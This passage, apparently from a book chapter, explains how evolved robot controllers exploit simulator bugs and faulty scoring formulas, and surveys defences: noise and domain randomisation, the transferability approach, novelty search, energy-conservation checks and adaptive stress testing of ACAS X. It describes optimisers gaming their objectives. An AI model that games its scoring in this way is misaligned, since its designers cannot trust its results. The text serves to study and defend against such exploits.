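Suppose an exploit scores 10 at one of ten friction settings and 0 at the rest, while the intended gait scores 2 at all of them. In a simulator fixed at the setting where the exploit works, it wins 10 to 2. When scores are averaged over all ten settings, it loses 2 to 1. If the exploit worked at three settings, it would average 3 and win again. This is a reason to score candidates by their worst trial, although searches that do so tend to favour very cautious designs.

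In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, to avoid obstacles and find a light. They varied the amount of noise in the simulation, then ran the controllers on the real robot. Simulated and real behaviour agreed best when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise. Too much noise can be as harmful as too little, because a controller may come to rely on random jolts in simulation, perhaps to get out of corners, and the real robot never receives them.

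In 1997 Jakobi took this further with minimal simulations. The programmer models only the interactions that the behaviour needs, and varies everything else so much between trials that a controller can't succeed by depending on it. A crude simulator can then be safer than a detailed one with a fixed error. Domain randomisation, which DrEureka used for its four-legged robot, applies the same principle to reinforcement learning.

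Randomisation works only on errors that change with the randomised settings. The Euler integration in Sims's first simulator added energy to a swinging flipper at any frequency, so random masses would have changed the amount of energy added without eliminating the error. Feldt's published runs tested each program on 25 landings with different aircraft, but a program that could overflow the force calculation on every landing would have passed them all. Varying the floor's friction within the ordinary range would not stop a tower from falling. Only *S* varies between trials, so an error in the measurement *M* or the formula *F* is the same in every trial.

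Designers can also test candidates on the real robot during the search, when there is still time to change course. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux described a way to do this with few trials in *The Transferability Approach* (2013). They argued that the highest scores in simulation often come from badly modelled physics, so a high simulated score and good transfer to the real robot tend to conflict. Their algorithm therefore treats the two as separate objectives:

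1. It runs a few candidates on the real robot and measures how far their behaviour differs from the simulation.
2. From these trials it builds a model that predicts the difference for the other candidates.
3. It selects for a high simulated score and a small predicted difference.
4. From time to time it tests another candidate on the robot and updates the model.

With about ten trials on the physical robot, the method found controllers that worked well on a small wheeled robot and on a four-legged one.

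The algorithm keeps any candidate that no other candidate beats on both objectives, rather than adding the objectives together. Suppose a twitching swimmer scores 10 in simulation with a difference of 9, and a swimmer that doesn't exploit the simulator scores 2 with a difference of 0.2. Neither beats the other on both objectives, so both survive, and a person has to choose the second one at the end. The predictions are also least reliable for behaviour unlike anything the robot has tried, which includes new exploits.

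Real-world trials reveal only what someone measures. For example, the flapping robot at Chalmers stood on its wing tips in a physical trial. Some trials are also too dangerous to run, such as testing a doubtful braking program on a manned aircraft when the cable might break.

### Searching for variety as well as high scores

An exploit does much of its damage by crowding out better designs before they have developed. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a radical answer in 2008, called *novelty search*, which ignores the objective and selects candidates for behaving differently from those before them. If β(*x*) describes the behaviour of candidate *x*, and *y*₁ to *y*ₖ are the *k* candidates whose behaviour is most similar, the score is

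$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}\big(\beta(x), \beta(y_i)\big)$$

In the toppling-pole example, each robot can be described by the number of steps it takes. After three poles have fallen over without taking a step, a fourth that also takes no steps scores 0 with *k* = 3, however tall it is. A clumsy robot that takes two steps scores 2, so it survives and may have descendants that walk.

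Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze. The ordinary fitness function rewarded robots for ending a short straight-line distance from the exit, and the hardest maze had dead ends near the exit. The fitness-based search solved that maze in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39. Straight-line distance misled the fitness-based search much as it misled the agents on the lava grids.

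Novelty search has no target to exploit, but its user still has to decide which of the many candidates has done the job. If a faulty formula makes that decision, it will pick the exploit. MAP-Elites has a similar limitation. If it grouped candidates by number of steps, it would keep both the best pole and the best walker. This would protect the walker, but a person would still have to discard the pole.

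The results of rewarding novelty also depend heavily on how the designer describes behaviour. A description that counted steps would reward a robot for trembling on the spot at 50 steps a second. Simulator errors can also produce a lot of novelty, because a creature that the faulty physics throws across the arena lands where no other has. The maze was a favourable test in this respect, since its walls limited where a robot could end up.

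### Checking the winners

All of these methods can let exploits through, so somebody has to examine the results. A sudden near-perfect score is a good reason to look. Suppose 5 per cent of runs end in an exploit. Suppose too that half of those produce a near-perfect score almost at once, while only one honest run in 200 does. The probability that such a score comes from an exploit is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.005} \approx 84\%$$

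If a modest improvement is equally common in both kinds of run, the probability stays at 5 per cent. That would explain why researchers catch the spectacular cases, and it suggests checking some ordinary-looking winners too. Even when the probability is 84 per cent, the score is a reason to investigate a solution but not to reject it, since Hodjat's rules passed every test.

Several checks are cheap enough for a program to apply to every winner. One compares the energy that a body gains or loses with the work that the recorded forces do on it:

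$$\text{error} = \left|\,\Delta E - \sum_t F_t\,\Delta x_t\,\right|$$

In the reconstruction of Feldt's overflow, the error equals the aircraft's entire energy. A second check is to repeat the trial with half the time step, which would barely change the speed of a swimmer that doesn't exploit the simulator but would greatly reduce the false energy gained by one that twitches. A third is to run the winner in a different simulator, which is unlikely to share the same bug.

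These checks catch errors in the simulated physics, but a falling tower passes them because its fall obeys conservation of energy. To catch errors in the scoring formula, a person has to watch the robot, or a program has to measure success with a measure that isn't part of the score, as Luo and colleagues did with the simulator's record of the drawers.

### Using search to find faults before deployment

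Researchers can also use an algorithm that is good at finding loopholes to search for them deliberately. In 1992 Alan Schultz, John Grefenstette and Kenneth De Jong used an evolutionary algorithm to test the controller of a simulated autonomous vehicle. Each candidate was a combination of faults, and the algorithm searched for combinations that made the controller perform notably badly or well.

Engineers have since applied the idea to aircraft. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend, and its designers computed its rules by optimising a numerical score. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a prototype with a method called *adaptive stress testing*. It searches for the most likely series of disturbances, such as unusual manoeuvres by the pilots, that ends in a near collision:

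$$\max \sum_t \log p(\text{disturbance}_t) \quad \text{subject to the aircraft coming too close}$$

The score includes probability because a search for failures can itself exploit its objective. If it scored only the near collision, it could steer the other aircraft through turns that no pilot would make, and the engineers would learn nothing about their system. If all disturbances follow a normal distribution, one disturbance of four standard deviations contributes −8 to the sum, while three of 1.5 standard deviations contribute about −3.4. When both series lead to a near collision, the search scores the three small disturbances higher because they are together about 100 times as likely.

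Since 2024, an annual contest for software-testing tools has included a drone category. Each entry places obstacles in a simulated world to make a drone running the widely used PX4 autopilot hit one or pass too close. Entrants face the same difficulty as the ACAS X testers, because an obstacle course that no drone could fly through would not reveal a fault in the autopilot.

If such a search finds a failure, engineers can replay it and repair the system, but finding none shows only that this search did not reach one in this simulator. A search of Feldt's simulator for landings with too much force would have missed the worst ones, because the simulator recorded their force as zero. A search for the largest energy error would have found them. Sims called it lazy to let evolving creatures find a simulator's bugs, but a search that uses energy error as its fitness function is a deliberate way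 to find them before anyone evolves a design that depends on them.
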